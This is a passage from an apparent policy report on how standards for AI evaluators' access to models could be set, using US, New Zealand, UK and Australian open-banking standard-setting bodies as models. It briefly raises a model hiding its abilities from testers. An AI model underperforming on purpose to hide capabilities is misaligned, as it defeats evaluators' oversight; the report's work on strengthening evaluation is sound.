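SecureBio sends its report to the developer before publication so the developer can identify confidential business information. SecureBio does not let the developer hide poor performance or unfavourable findings, and if it omits anything, it states whether the omission affects its conclusions. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend a similar process for embedded evaluators, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer would then publish a response saying which recommendations it accepts and when it will carry them out.

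METR had most of these rights at Anthropic, and readers still could not see the evidence it found most informative. A standard could narrow the problem by listing the kinds of information a developer may redact. It could also set a deadline for the developer's review, after which the evaluator is free to publish. For material that has to stay secret, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the full report go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator. People with the power to act would then see the reasoning withheld from the public.

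Charnock, Williams and colleagues also mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before the findings are published, as a way to make companies more willing to take part. They might have that effect, but a company that could withdraw after reading an unfavourable draft could veto publication. A standard that allowed this would undo its other protections for the evaluator.

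When a developer refuses a request, the evaluator needs a quick answer from someone other than the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose independent mediation. They also say auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company has no adequate reason for refusing, as is established practice in financial auditing. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose escalating serious unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body, and then to a government body if that fails. A mediator who takes a week can't help an evaluator who has five days, unless the standard extends the evaluation during the dispute.

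An evaluator that wins a dispute may also worry that the developer won't invite it back. Adan and colleagues argue that evaluators need continuity, including the ability to continue their work from one model release to the next. A clause could commit the developer to admitting the same evaluator for a fixed number of releases, or require it to explain its reasons to somebody outside the company before dropping the evaluator.

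### Numbers and judgement

A standard can set precise values for many of these terms, including the days of notice before an evaluation, the evaluation's length, the daily quota of runs and the service's minimum uptime. It can also set deadlines for the developer to answer requests and review drafts. A conformance test could check most of these from the service's logs. Lists of functions and documents can be nearly as precise. For example, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a draft EU text lists model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that employees have.

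Other terms need judgement. People can disagree in good faith about whether a test version is close enough to the released one, whether a change to a model is large enough to require new tests, or whether publishing a paragraph would help a competitor. They will disagree most about whether access was "sufficient", because that depends on the question the evaluation is meant to answer. Five days of black-box API access may be enough to check whether a model refuses plainly worded requests for help with a weapon, but useless for finding out whether it hides its abilities.

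A standard can sometimes reduce the judgement to one choice, the failure rate worth detecting. If it requires enough runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the evaluator needs about 3,000 runs for a failure rate of one in 1,000 and about 30,000 for one in 10,000. Whoever chooses the rate would presumably set it much lower for help with a biological weapon than for a rude reply. That choice determines the quota, so the developer can't claim that 500 runs are enough when the chosen rate is one in 1,000.

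No formula can determine which engineer an evaluator should interview or whether a missing set of transcripts matters. For such questions, a standard can only set the procedure for requests and appeals. Without that procedure, an evaluator can still state in its public report where its access fell short, as SecureBio already does.

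## Recognising a private standard-setting body: open banking in the United States and New Zealand

A regulator can draft these clauses and keep them up to date itself, or it can recognise a private body to do so and check how that body reaches its decisions. The United States chose the second approach for bank data. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law on financial regulation, entitles consumers to the records that banks hold on their accounts, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the rules that implement this right.

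The CFPB's *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights; Industry Standard-Setting* (2024) gives two reasons for using an industry body. Detailed technical requirements in a federal regulation could soon be out of date, whereas an industry body could revise its standard as technology changed. The agency would also avoid the cost of maintaining its own standard. Both reasons apply to AI evaluation, where Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues already expect to revise the access levels they proposed in January 2026.

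The CFPB published its criteria for recognising standard-setting bodies in June 2024, four months before the main rule, which required banks to share data. Companies had told the CFPB that compliance would cost more if they did not know early which standards would count. The CFPB planned to let banks cite their use of a recognised body's standard as evidence of compliance.

### How recognition works

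The CFPB's guide for applicants sets out a procedure that another regulator could copy almost unchanged.

1. The regulator publishes its criteria. A body that is thinking of applying can meet officials first.
2. The body applies in writing. It explains how it meets each criterion and supplies evidence such as its bylaws, fee schedules, membership lists and minutes.
3. The regulator may publish the application and invite comments, and it expects the applicant to answer any objections in writing.
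4. The regulator compares the body's written policies with its actual practice, then recognises it or declines. If the body falls slightly short, the regulator can grant "contingent recognition", which becomes full recognition once the body has carried out an agreed plan.
5. A recognised body works under published conditions for up to five years. It must supply information on request and report any material change within ten days. The regulator may reserve the right to observe its work or take part in it.
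6. A body that wants a further term applies at least 180 days before the first one ends. The regulator can change or withdraw recognition at any time, but expects to give reasons and a chance to put things right.

The CFPB estimated that applying for recognition would take only 120 hours of staff time, or $10,604, and expected no more than nine applicants. It first proposed that recognition last three years, then extended the term to five so that banks could rely on a standard for longer and bodies would be more willing to apply. It kept a time limit because having to reapply gives a body a reason to maintain good governance.

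A standard counts only while a recognised body maintains it, so withdrawing a body's recognition would also remove the benefit of its standard for every bank relying on it. The CFPB expected to withdraw recognition rarely and promised guidance for the transition if it did. A regulator would find withdrawal even harder if it had recognised only one body, which seems likely in a field as small as AI evaluation.

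### The five criteria

The CFPB's *§ 1033.141 Standard-setting bodies* contains the criteria themselves. All five concern how a body makes decisions.

Openness means that every interested party can take a meaningful part in developing standards. The rule names consumer and other public interest groups, banks, firms that receive the data, trade associations, and data aggregators, which connect apps to many banks at once. When it announced the rule, the CFPB said it would not recognise a body "rigged in favor of any set of industry players". It added firms that receive the data to the list after commenters warned that financial technology firms, or fintechs, might be left out. One commenter said banks had gained undue influence in a foreign standard-setting body because it excluded fintechs. The CFPB rejected a trade group's request to limit openness to a body's own members, because it wanted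 non-members to be able to consult the materials behind a standard too.

Balance requires a body to spread decision-making power across all these parties, including in its committees, with meaningful representation for large and small firms. The test is that "no single interest or set of interests dominates decision-making". Some companies have more than one role; a bank may own a budgeting app, for example. The CFPB therefore looks at who owns a participant and where its main commercial interest lies. If a company votes as a bank but earns most of its money as a third-party provider, that counts against the body's balance. An AI body would likewise have to decide whether Faculty, whose parent company has commercial ties to Anthropic, belongs with the evaluators or the developers.

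The due process and appeals criterion requires written public procedures, adequate notice of meetings, and enough time to study drafts and prepare objections. Participants must be able to see one another's objections, and the body must resolve conflicts impartially and hear appeals about procedure. A member could therefore appeal a committee vote held without proper notice, but the rule gives it no right to appeal because it thinks the standard is technically poor.

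Consensus means general agreement, which need not be unanimous, but two commenters wanted a stricter test. A trade group for third-party providers proposed that a standard should fail if all the banks or all the third-party providers opposed it. A bank-side commenter argued that banks should have to agree, since most of the obligations would fall on them. The CFPB rejected both ideas, saying that privileging one group would give it "unwarranted influence". AI developers could make nearly the same argument as the bank-side commenter, because an access standard would place most of its duties on them.

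The transparency criterion requires a body to publish its procedures for taking part and for developing standards, but not to hold open debates. Several trade groups asked for anonymity so that members would speak freely, and the CFPB replied that a body may conceal who said what, provided this does not undermine the other criteria.

A commenter also suggested judging whether a body's standards were relevant to open banking. The CFPB did not make relevance a criterion, though it may consider it. A body could therefore meet all five criteria and still produce a weak standard. In AI evaluation, an open and balanced body could agree on five days of access, and under similar criteria the regulator would have no ground to object.

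### The Financial Data Exchange

The Financial Data Exchange (FDX), a non-profit operating in the United States and Canada, was one of the bodies that applied. It began as a subsidiary of an association through which financial firms share information about security threats. The CFPB's *Decision and Order* (2025) reports that FDX has more than 200 members, including banks, fintechs, data aggregators, trade bodies and consumer groups. Its members included many of the largest participants in American open banking.

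FDX already had a widely used API standard. Datos Insights' *CFPB Final Rulemaking on Dodd-Frank Section 1033*, a consultancy's account of FDX's application for recognition, reports 94 million customers in autumn 2024 and more than 620 types of financial data. In April 2024, six months after the CFPB proposed its criteria and before it had granted FDX recognition, FDX's board ordered a series of governance reforms, which Datos Insights attributes in part to the application.

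The reformed board has 26 seats. Banks and other firms that hold customer data elect 12 directors, and third-party providers elect another 12. The other two seats belong to non-commercial members such as consumer groups. Each member has one vote within its own group, except for some seats that councils of smaller and non-commercial members fill. At least one of each commercial group's seats goes to a smaller firm. Members choose which group they belong to, but other members can challenge the choice. FDX must consider who owns the member when it decides the appeal.

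Any member can propose a new standard or a change to an existing one through a request for comment. The proposal then needs majorities in the relevant task forces, working groups and board committees. Each working group and committee has one chair from the banks and one from the third-party providers, and neither chair can block work that the members generally support. Only the board can adopt a standard, and adoption needs two-thirds of the votes at the meeting. A majority of directors must attend, including at least three from each commercial side.

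With all 26 directors voting, the two-thirds rule requires 18 votes to pass a standard. The 12 bank directors and two non-commercial directors together have 14, so they need at least four third-party directors. Nine votes can block a standard, so either commercial side can block one with its 12 votes, but the two non-commercial directors cannot do so alone. The CFPB had refused to give either side a formal veto, but each has one in practice if its directors attend and vote together. If only three bank directors came to a meeting with all 12 third-party directors, the third-party side could pass a standard by 12 votes to three.

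A board on this model would stop AI developers from writing an access standard on their own, but they could still block changes by voting together. This would favour them most at the start, when blocking the first standard would leave none in place.

### Objections, and the CFPB's decision

Datos Insights counted 13 public comments on FDX's application. Supporters pointed to how many people already used the standard, but some of them also had reservations. Commenters raised questions about the representation of small firms, the composition of the board, the cost of membership and whether new standards would apply retroactively. Some wanted the CFPB to wait until FDX had a clear plan for completing its reforms. Others thought a separate, neutral body should certify companies' compliance with the standard.

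Large institutions also favoured a stricter set of security methods, which small and medium-sized firms considered beyond their means. Evaluators could face a similar dispute. A clause requiring a sealed laboratory and full-time security staff might suit a large auditing firm but exclude a nonprofit with ten employees.

America's Credit Unions' *CFPB approves FDX application to issue standards for open banking* shows that support for FDX did not depend on support for the data-sharing rule. The trade group generally disliked the rule, but it had asked the CFPB to recognise an established body quickly and named FDX as an example. With a recognised standard, its members would at least know how to share data if they had to.

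On 8 January 2025, twelve days before President Trump took office, the CFPB recognised FDX until 8 January 2030. It granted full recognition, although parts of FDX's new structure "remain to be fully built out" and FDX had not yet held the first election under its new bylaws. FDX could not adopt a recognised standard until that election produced a board with the required balance.

The order answers some of the objections through its conditions. The main ones were:

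- FDX's existing standards did not count automatically. Its new board had to adopt them again, by the same vote as a new standard.
- FDX had to make recognised standards available free of charge, on the same terms for members and non-members. It could require users to accept its licence and pass checks on identity and sanctions.
- Within 180 days, FDX had to adopt a policy on conflicts of interest and a policy to stop members from gaining influence over standards by making extra payments.
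- FDX had to review its fees regularly, to make sure that they did not keep people out, and check whether its councils for small firms and non-commercial members were effective.
- From early 2026, FDX had to report every quarter on who was using its standards, unless it ran a public register where users could declare this themselves.
- FDX could not claim that the CFPB had endorsed it.

The CFPB said its recognition of FDX did not depend on the substance of any FDX standard, current or future, so small firms that found the security methods too demanding would have to raise the matter within FDX. It accepted two non-commercial seats as adequate on paper, but said it would consider further conditions if the arrangement failed to protect consumers' interests in practice.

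These conditions would apply to AI evaluation with little change, except for the one on consumers. Bank customers can also protect themselves by refusing to share their data or by changing banks. The people a dangerous AI model might harm may not be its users, and two seats in 26 would give them little representation.

### The fate of the section 1033 rule

Financial Data Exchange's *FDX Recognized by CFPB as a Standard-Setting Body* (2025) said that recognition gave "helpful clarity" to firms hurrying to comply with the new rule. Less than ten months later, a court barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule.

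Forcht Bank, a Kentucky community bank, and two trade groups, the Kentucky Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, had sued the CFPB as soon as it completed the main rule in October 2024. Under the Trump administration, the CFPB first planned to abandon the rule, then decided to replace it (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Reversing course, CFPB says it will issue revised open banking rule*, 2025). It asked the court to suspend the case while it worked on the new version. The order in the Eastern District of Kentucky's *Forcht Bank, N.A., et. al. v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, et. al* quotes the CFPB's plan for "substantially revising" the rule.

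The court suspended the case on 29 July 2025 but left the compliance deadlines in place, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Court pauses lawsuit over Section 1033 data sharing rule* (2025). Banks were preparing to comply with a rule that the CFPB intended to replace, and the plaintiffs went back to court for relief. ABA Banking Journal's *Kentucky federal court enjoins CFPB from enforcing current 1033 final rule* (2025) reports that Judge Danny Reeves issued a preliminary injunction against enforcement on 29 October. He found that the rule probably exceeded the CFPB's legal authority and was arbitrary and capricious, according to Mondaq's *Open Banking Regulation In 2026*. The appeal, the Sixth Circuit's *Forcht Bank, NA, et al v. CFPB, et al* (2026), was on hold in mid-2026 while the CFPB worked on the replacement.

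The CFPB has been slow to replace the rule. In August 2025 it asked for comments on data security, privacy, who may act as a consumer's representative, and what fees banks may charge (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB invites comments on new Section 1033 open banking rule*, 2025). Later that year it planned to shorten the process with an "interim" final rule (American Banker, *CFPB to issue 'interim' final rule on 1033 open banking*). In August 2026 it instead sent an ordinary proposal to the White House for review, without publishing it (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 “Open Banking” Proposal to OIRA for Review*, 2026). The rewrite was still "forthcoming" on 1 September (Ward, *What Nonbank Lenders Should Watch In 'Open Banking' Redo*, 2026). Experts expected either banks or fintechs to sue once it was published, depending on what it said about fees (Berry, *CFPB's open-banking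 plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, 2026).

The CFPB sought comments on four subjects, none of which was standard-setting bodies. A dispute about other parts of the same rule weakened FDX's legal position, and FDX could not have prevented this by improving its voting or membership.

The criteria remain in the federal code, in a part last amended on 17 January 2025 (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1033*), and FDX's term still runs to 2030 under the order. But recognition was meant to work through the main rule. In June 2024 the CFPB acknowledged that recognition alone imposed no duties on banks, and that it expected no effect on industry standards unless a later rule referred to them. Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026), a law firm's note from April, says the main rule is still on the books but has no practical effect, because of the injunction.

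FDX still has its members and its API, since it had both before the CFPB recognised it. Banks and apps have commercial reasons to connect without a legal duty, because their shared customers want them to, and they have kept negotiating terms in private. An opinion article, *New open banking rule can help Arizonans in remote areas*, says that JPMorgan Chase reportedly reached pricing agreements with 95% of major data aggregators while the rule was frozen. It presents this as proof that the market can manage without a mandate. The figure is second-hand, and it does not show whether the aggregators thought the prices were fair or accepted them because they needed access to the country's largest bank.

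If a court suspended the duty behind an AI standard-setting body's standard, developers would have weaker reasons than banks do to keep following it, because few of their customers will leave over an evaluator getting four days of access instead of 20. Evaluators would then return to the private contracts they have now.

A legislature could reduce this risk by writing both the duty to give access and the power to recognise a body into statute. Section 1033 directs the CFPB to promote standardised data formats, but several companies and trade groups disputed whether that included recognising private bodies, and the CFPB had to rely partly on its general powers. A clear statute would settle that dispute, but a new administration could still neglect the system, for instance by leaving applications unanswered. Having more than one source of authority might also help. Mondaq reports that American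 states have begun to consider their own open banking rules. A body recognised by several states would not depend on a single federal rule, though it might have to satisfy several sets of criteria.

### The New Zealand proposal

New Zealand's government was preparing its own customer data law, the Customer and Product Data Bill, while the CFPB worked on its rule. In October 2024 Payments NZ's API Centre (2024), an industry standards body, proposed adapting the American recognition model for the bill. It described the idea as "like accreditation, but for standards organisations". Under the proposal, the chief executive of the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment would recognise public or private bodies for particular sectors and keep a public register of them.

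The API Centre offered a list of criteria for discussion, most of them close to the CFPB's. It added a separate criterion on inclusion, under which a body would actively seek the views of specialists in consumer protection, equity, digital inclusion and te ao Māori (the Māori world view). Another would require the body to publish a policy on how it develops and retires its technical standards. The API Centre and the CFPB differ more on how long recognition lasts and what happens when it ends.

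| | CFPB | API Centre's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Up to five years | At least five years |
| Agreement needed for a standard | General agreement, not necessarily unanimity | Consensus if possible, otherwise a "meaningful majority" |
| Appeals | On procedure | Not limited to procedure |
| Grounds for withdrawing recognition | Breach of conditions, failure to meet the criteria, or no longer warranting recognition for another reason | The body's own request, its incapacity, closure or insolvency, or a material breach |
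| Existing standards after withdrawal | Lose their recognised status | Keep their status |

The API Centre's version gives the body more security and the regulator less control. A minimum term of five years, with few grounds for ending it early, would protect a body from a change of government, but it would also protect one that kept to its procedures while its standards fell behind. The API Centre does not say how large a "meaningful majority" has to be, which affects how easily one side could pass or block a standard. If FDX's board decided by a simple majority of 14 votes out of 26, the 12 directors on one side would need only two allies to pass a standard, and neither side could block one without help.

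The proposal also divides the work differently. The government would decide which data holders had to share data, which minimum version of the standard they had to follow, and by when. The recognised body would decide what that version contained, and regulations could not cover any subject the law left to the body. Under the same arrangement, an AI regulator could order developers to follow version 2 of an access standard by July. But if version 2 had no clause on raw reasoning, the regulator could not add one itself and would have to persuade the body to add it.

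Companies accredited to request data would have to register as members of a recognised body, which would ensure that those who use a standard have some connection with the body that writes it. If membership carried fees, a small evaluator might find it expensive, so the CFPB's condition on reviewing fees would be worth borrowing.

The API Centre stood to gain from its proposal because, as an existing standards body, it would be an obvious candidate for recognition. In its paper, it argues that the model is "particularly compelling" where the law aims to use an existing body's resources. The paper is an industry submission on a bill and does not describe New Zealand law. It is useful as an example of how to design such a model, but it offers no evidence of how well the design works.

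Its most useful idea for evaluators is that a standard should remain valid even if the body that wrote it loses recognition. Data holders that had already adopted the standard would remain compliant, and accredited companies would keep their legal right of access. Under a similar clause, an evaluator halfway through a 20-day test would keep the remaining ten days if a regulator withdrew the standard-setting body's recognition. The clause would not have protected FDX's standards from the Kentucky injunction, because the court suspended enforcement of the banks' duty to share data and did not change FDX's recognition.

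## Creating a standard-setting body by order or statute: open banking in the United Kingdom and Australia

A regulator that relies on recognition needs a suitable body to apply. The United Kingdom had no common standard for sharing account data in 2016, so its competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), ordered nine banks to create and fund a body to write one. Australia passed a law that made public officials responsible for setting standards. In both countries one person could settle a standard over the banks' objections, whereas the banks on FDX's board can block one by voting together. Millions of people now use services built on the British standard. But the body that wrote it cost more than seven times the first estimate, and an investigation found that bullying was commonplace there.

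### The order of 2017

The CMA began investigating retail banking in November 2014. By August 2016 it had concluded that older and larger banks did not have to compete hard enough for customers, and that smaller rivals found it difficult to grow. One of its remedies was to let customers share their account records with other firms, which could look for a better deal for them. According to *Open Banking Lessons Learned Review* (Baker, 2022), the idea of a special body to write the standard came from a working group that the Treasury set up in 2015.

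The Competition and Markets Authority needed no new statute, because the Enterprise Act 2002 already let it impose remedies for the competition problems it had found. Its *Retail Banking Market Investigation Order 2017* applied to Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Nationwide, Royal Bank of Scotland and Santander, and in Northern Ireland to AIB, Bank of Ireland and Danske Bank. A regulator could impose a similar order on AI developers without new legislation only if it already had a similar general power over them.

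The nine banks had to set up an "Implementation Entity", which became the Open Banking Implementation Entity (OBIE). It would write two standards and make them available free of charge. One covered public information, such as branch locations, prices and terms. The other covered customers' transactions, and payments that a third-party provider makes on a customer's behalf with the customer's explicit consent. The order listed the subjects the standards had to address, including data formats, security, permissions, the approval of providers and redress for customers, but left the technical content to OBIE.

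The banks also had a large part in designing the body. The CMA's *Update on retail banking investigation* (2016) records that they submitted proposals for its structure, membership, governance and funding, as the CMA had required. The CMA then made the agreed arrangements binding. According to the CMA's *Retail Banking Market Investigation Explanatory Note*, the banks paid £2 million to start the programme and work out what the rest of it would need. They split the costs by UK market share and paid six to nine months in advance.

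### What the trustee could decide

Each of the nine banks had a seat on OBIE's steering group. Five other members represented fintechs, payment firms, smaller "challenger" banks and other outside interests, and had the same voting rights as the banks. Two members represented consumers and small businesses, and four government bodies sent observers. The nine banks therefore outnumbered the five other members with equal votes, but this mattered less than it would have on FDX's board because the steering group was mainly a forum for consultation.

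The order gave the final say to one person, the implementation trustee. The banks appointed him with the CMA's approval, and he kept the post unless the CMA found a reason to end his term. He chaired the steering group and had to seek consensus. If he could not reach it, or if a deadline was at risk, the order required him "to impose a decision". The banks had to follow his written directions unless these conflicted with the order or the CMA's directions. He needed the CMA's approval to change the timetable, the budget or the body's governance.

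An AI regulator could give a trustee similar powers. If developers and evaluators disagreed about whether the lowest access level should include a model's raw reasoning, the trustee would decide, and developers could not block the first standard by voting against it. They could still complain to the regulator, so the trustee's independence would depend on how well the regulator resisted their pressure.

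In practice the trustee also sought agreement on what OBIE should do. A European law, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), required banks to give authorised firms access to payment accounts from January 2018, and it covered more kinds of account than the CMA's order. In OBIE's *Proposed Amendments to Agreed Arrangements* (2017), the trustee proposed extending the standards so that banks could use them to comply with the directive. He wrote that this work complemented the order but did not "fall within the legal mandate of the Order". He therefore discussed the proposal several times with the steering group and held a short consultation before asking the CMA to approve it.

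He was stricter about deadlines. In April 2019, on his recommendation, the CMA issued formal directions to five banks that had fallen behind, mainly on features for mobile apps. The other four had met the deadline, according to OBIE's *CMA Issues Directions to 5 Banks* (2019).

OBIE could also recommend new obligations. For example, it proposed that the nine banks support variable recurring payments, which let a customer authorise a provider once to make a series of payments of different sizes within set limits. The CMA's *Retail banking market investigation* page records that the CMA approved this in July 2021 for "sweeping", or moving money automatically between a customer's own accounts. An app could then move a customer's spare money out of a current account that paid no interest.

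Baker attributes much of the technical success to the order's lack of detail. In 2017 nobody could have specified everything the standards would need, and the CMA would have had to amend a more detailed order whenever the technology changed. However, the lack of detail also left the banks and the trustee to argue over what the order covered, which Baker found caused tension between them.

### Delays and costs

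The CMA expected the banks to finish by January 2018, the deadline for PSD2. Some of those involved thought this unrealistic at the time. OBIE's timetable changed in November 2017, July 2018 and May 2020, partly because new requirements were added and partly because some banks needed more time. The CMA did not announce that the programme was complete until the year before August 2025, more than six years late.

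The CMA had also estimated that OBIE and its trustee would cost the industry no more than £20 million. By October 2021 the cost had passed £150 million, according to White (2021), in *Investigation of Open Banking Limited*. This figure covers the body itself and not what the nine banks spent on their own systems. White gives several reasons for the increase:

- The original estimate assumed that the banks would lend OBIE staff. For most of its existence it relied entirely on contractors, who cost more.
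- PSD2 and other extensions added work, some of it with the banks' own approval.
- The trustee appointed in 2017, Imran Gulamhuseinwala, interpreted the order as giving him wide discretion to promote open banking.
- Some banks failed to deliver the original work on time, and the pandemic may have caused further delay.

White did not decide whether the trustee's interpretation of the order was right, but she found that guaranteed funding from the banks, combined with little outside scrutiny, created a risk that managers would not press hard enough for good value. This is a weakness of making companies pay for a body they do not control. The banks had a reason to watch the budget but no clear right to approve it, and the CMA could approve extra work without paying for it.

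### The 2021 investigation

In 2020 an anonymous whistleblower sent the CMA a written complaint about OBIE's leaders. That September the CMA appointed Alison White, a non-executive director with no previous connection to banking, to chair an independent investigation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya carried out 61 interviews with 49 people. The investigation covered conflicts of interest, procurement, governance, discrimination, tax and the conduct of the trustee and the programme director. White later added OBIE's late accounts and its treatment of staff, as more witnesses made complaints.

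The investigators found no corruption and no evidence of systemic discrimination. They thought the trustee and his senior team had delivered the technical programme effectively. Most contractors had declared their outside interests properly, but OBIE then did too little about them. For example, some contractors had the chance to divert potential customers to their own companies, and OBIE had no controls to prevent it. There was no conclusive evidence that anyone did so.

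Their findings on OBIE's workplace were much worse. An "overwhelming" number of the people interviewed described it as toxic. Until mid-2019 the finance director also ran human resources for about 200 staff. Managers ended contracts abruptly, and OBIE often investigated complaints without interviewing the people who had made them. In two cases, contractors appeared to have lost their contracts or suffered in other ways for reporting wrongdoing. The trustee and the programme director also failed to keep a whistleblower's complaint confidential.

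White traced these problems to how the body had been set up. The trustee had to run OBIE while supervising both OBIE and the nine banks that funded it, known as the CMA9. For most of his term the company had two directors, and then he was the only one. At no point was there an independent director to challenge his decisions. Nobody was sure who set his pay, who could appoint directors or how much financial information the banks could demand. In a passage that Baker quotes, White concluded that OBIE's governance "clearly fell down the cracks between the CMA and the CMA9".

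The investigation itself had limits. White's oversight committee was formally a committee of OBIE's board, and its only other member was a CMA director, though the CMA separated him from its other work on the matter. White says nobody influenced her conclusions, and she did blame the CMA. But she made no findings on what the CMA or the banks did before Gulamhuseinwala became trustee, the period in which they designed the body.

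Baker's review covers some of that earlier period. The CMA commissioned it from one of its own non-executive directors, so the regulator was in effect examining itself, but the findings are critical. The CMA had assumed that OBIE would last two years, so it paid little attention to how the company would be run. It then left oversight to a team of three to six people who also had other work. The team supervised the technical programme well but did not supervise OBIE's governance, and the CMA's board took little notice until 2020.

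In late 2019 Gulamhuseinwala, the trustee, himself recommended that OBIE appoint a non-executive director, which suggests he was open to some check on his power. CMA staff thought the proposal belonged in a later discussion about the future of open banking and did not pass it on to the CMA's executives. The order required the nine banks to use their "best endeavours" to keep OBIE to its agreed arrangements, but gave them no clear role in running it and no formal way to raise concerns with senior people at the CMA.

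The CMA accepted that the failings were significant. In the CMA's *Update on Open Banking*, its chair called them "simply unacceptable". Charlotte Crosswell became the new trustee. techUK's *Open Banking, governance and next steps* (2021) reports that the CMA prioritised appointing non-executive directors to OBIE's board. OBIE also gained a chief executive and a director of people and HR, according to Payment Expert's *CMA needs to strengthen open banking oversight and management in latest review* (2022). It had already replaced most of its contractors with employees, and had 77 employees by March 2021.

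Baker made seven recommendations to the CMA, including setting out in advance who is responsible for what, deciding how a remedy will end, and fixing points at which the regulator must reconsider a body's scope, cost and governance. She thought such reviews in 2017 and 2018 would probably have exposed some of the problems earlier.

These recommendations would be easy to apply to an AI body at the start. A regulator could let the trustee settle disputes over the access standard but have someone else check developers' compliance. It could also appoint independent directors before the body hired any staff. The regulator should not assume that the body will be temporary. OBIE's founders expected to publish a standard and finish, but an AI access standard would need revising for as long as companies released new kinds of model.

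### The planned successor

The order bound only nine banks and was never meant to govern open banking permanently. In March 2022 the CMA, the Treasury and two financial regulators announced a joint committee to plan what would follow. The committee asked banks, fintechs and consumer representatives for proposals, and the resulting Future Entity Working Group (2023) expected a new body to start taking over in the third quarter of 2024, but this did not happen. By August 2025 the joint committee had closed and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, was in charge.

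The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 provides the legal basis that the CMA's order could not. It lets the Treasury make regulations giving the FCA powers over "interface bodies", which set standards or make other arrangements for an interface through which firms share data. The FCA's *Design of the Future Entity for UK Open Banking* (2025) sets out how one such body would replace OBIE, which it refers to by its company name, Open Banking Limited.

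| | OBIE under the 2017 order | Successor, as the FCA planned it in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An order by the competition regulator | FCA rules, once the Treasury has made regulations under the 2025 Act |
| Who chooses its leaders | The nine banks appointed the trustee, with the CMA's approval | A committee of two bank representatives, two from third-party providers, one each for consumers and business users, and an independent adviser |
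| Who decides | The trustee, subject to the CMA | An independent board, subject to the FCA's rules |
| Who advises | The steering group and open advisory groups | Advisory groups and a consumer panel |
| Who pays | The nine banks, by market share | Banks and third-party providers, with separate charges for premium services |
| Power over banks | The trustee could direct the nine banks, and the CMA could enforce the order | None of its own; it would monitor banks' performance and report to the FCA |

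The plan corrects several of the faults that White found. A board would replace the single trustee, and its members would have to act independently of any other job they held in the industry. The body would monitor compliance, but the FCA would enforce the rules. More firms would share the cost, though some consultation respondents feared that the largest contributors would gain more influence.

The appointments committee would have seven members. The FCA does not specify whether it would decide by simple majority. If it did, the two bank representatives would need two more votes to choose a director, and the banks and third-party providers together could outvote the other three members. On a similar committee for AI, developers and evaluators could together choose a board that suited them both and took less account of the public.

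The working group planning OBIE's successor needed OBIE's past costs to test different ways of dividing them among firms, but OBIE took legal advice and refused to provide the figures on competition grounds. The group therefore had to recommend funding models without knowing what any of them would cost a given firm. A regulator that creates a body for AI could avoid this by requiring the body to publish accounts detailed enough for others to plan from.

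In August 2025 the FCA had not decided whether the successor would be an entirely new company or develop out of OBIE. It still had to hold industry workshops and consult on its rules, and the Treasury still had to make its regulations. The FCA promised to say more about setting up the body by the end of that year. The CMA continues to oversee the work the order requires until the new framework is certain enough for the CMA to review the order.

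The CMA must keep the order under review, and any bank can ask it to change or cancel the order if circumstances change. Two respondents told the FCA that the CMA should revoke the order immediately. Lloyds Banking Group, one of the nine, has welcomed a wider CMA review of its market remedies and included the 2017 order in its submission. OBIE's legal basis has nevertheless lasted much longer than that of FDX, whose recognition lost most of its practical effect within ten months. The British order was made under a settled statute, and it created OBIE and the duty to share data at the same time.

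### Australia's public body

Australia gave a public official the role that the UK had given a trustee. A 2019 amendment to Australia's Competition and Consumer Act created the Consumer Data Right, which began with banking and later extended to energy. Under the Act, a minister appoints a Data Standards Chair, who makes the technical standards, and a Data Standards Body, which drafts them for the chair. The first such body was Data61, part of the national science agency, and the Treasury later took over the work.

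The chair must set up an advisory committee that includes consumer and privacy representatives, and must normally publish a draft for comment before making a standard. Banks can sit on the committee and respond to the draft, but the chair decides. The government pays for the drafting, while banks pay to build and run their own systems.

This gives one person roughly as much power over the content of a standard as the British trustee had, but without the conflict that White criticised. The chair does not run a company that the banks pay for, and the competition regulator, not the chair, enforces the system. Because the body is publicly funded, the banks cannot pressure it by disputing its budget. However, a government can cut that budget or leave the post to someone who does little with it.

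For AI, the Australian approach would suit a country that already employs people who test models, such as the UK with its AI Security Institute. These staff would know which forms of access matter and could draft a standard without relying on developers for every detail. But if the institute that wrote the standard also evaluated models, it would be setting rules for its own access, and developers would have reason to ask for a separate chair.

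### Adoption, and the limits of a mandate

The UK had more than 5 million users of open banking services in May 2022, and more than 300 firms had joined OBIE's directory of authorised providers, according to Baker. The CMA has cited an estimate that half of the country's small businesses used such services. The FCA counted 13.3 million active users in March 2025, 40% more than in 2024. All these figures come from regulators with an interest in the policy's success, or from a review that one of them commissioned. Their definitions of a user may differ, but the increase is too large for that to explain it.

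OBIE's £150 million comes to about £30 for each of open banking's 5 million users in 2022, excluding what the banks spent on their own systems. The cost per user has probably fallen since then, as the number of users has more than doubled. An AI standard-setting body could not spread its costs this way, because only a few dozen evaluators would use its standard directly. It would have to justify its costs by the value of better evaluations to everyone else.

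The economics consultancy Oxera argued in 2023 that a mandate gives banks little incentive to do more than comply. This is plausible in Britain, where the order required banks to provide the data free of charge and they earned nothing directly by providing it well. The growth in users since 2023 shows that compliance alone can support a popular service, but not that banks did more than they had to.

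Variable recurring payments are a better test of Oxera's argument. The CMA made the nine banks support them for sweeping, but customers could also use them to pay utility bills or taxes. For those uses, the industry had to agree on prices and how to settle disputes. Four years after the CMA approved the mandate for sweeping, no commercial scheme was running, though the FCA expected one to start later in 2025. The delay fits Oxera's argument, but a lack of incentive may not fully explain it. The FCA also pointed to competing interests and unequal market power among the firms, which can delay an agreement even when all of them would profit from it.

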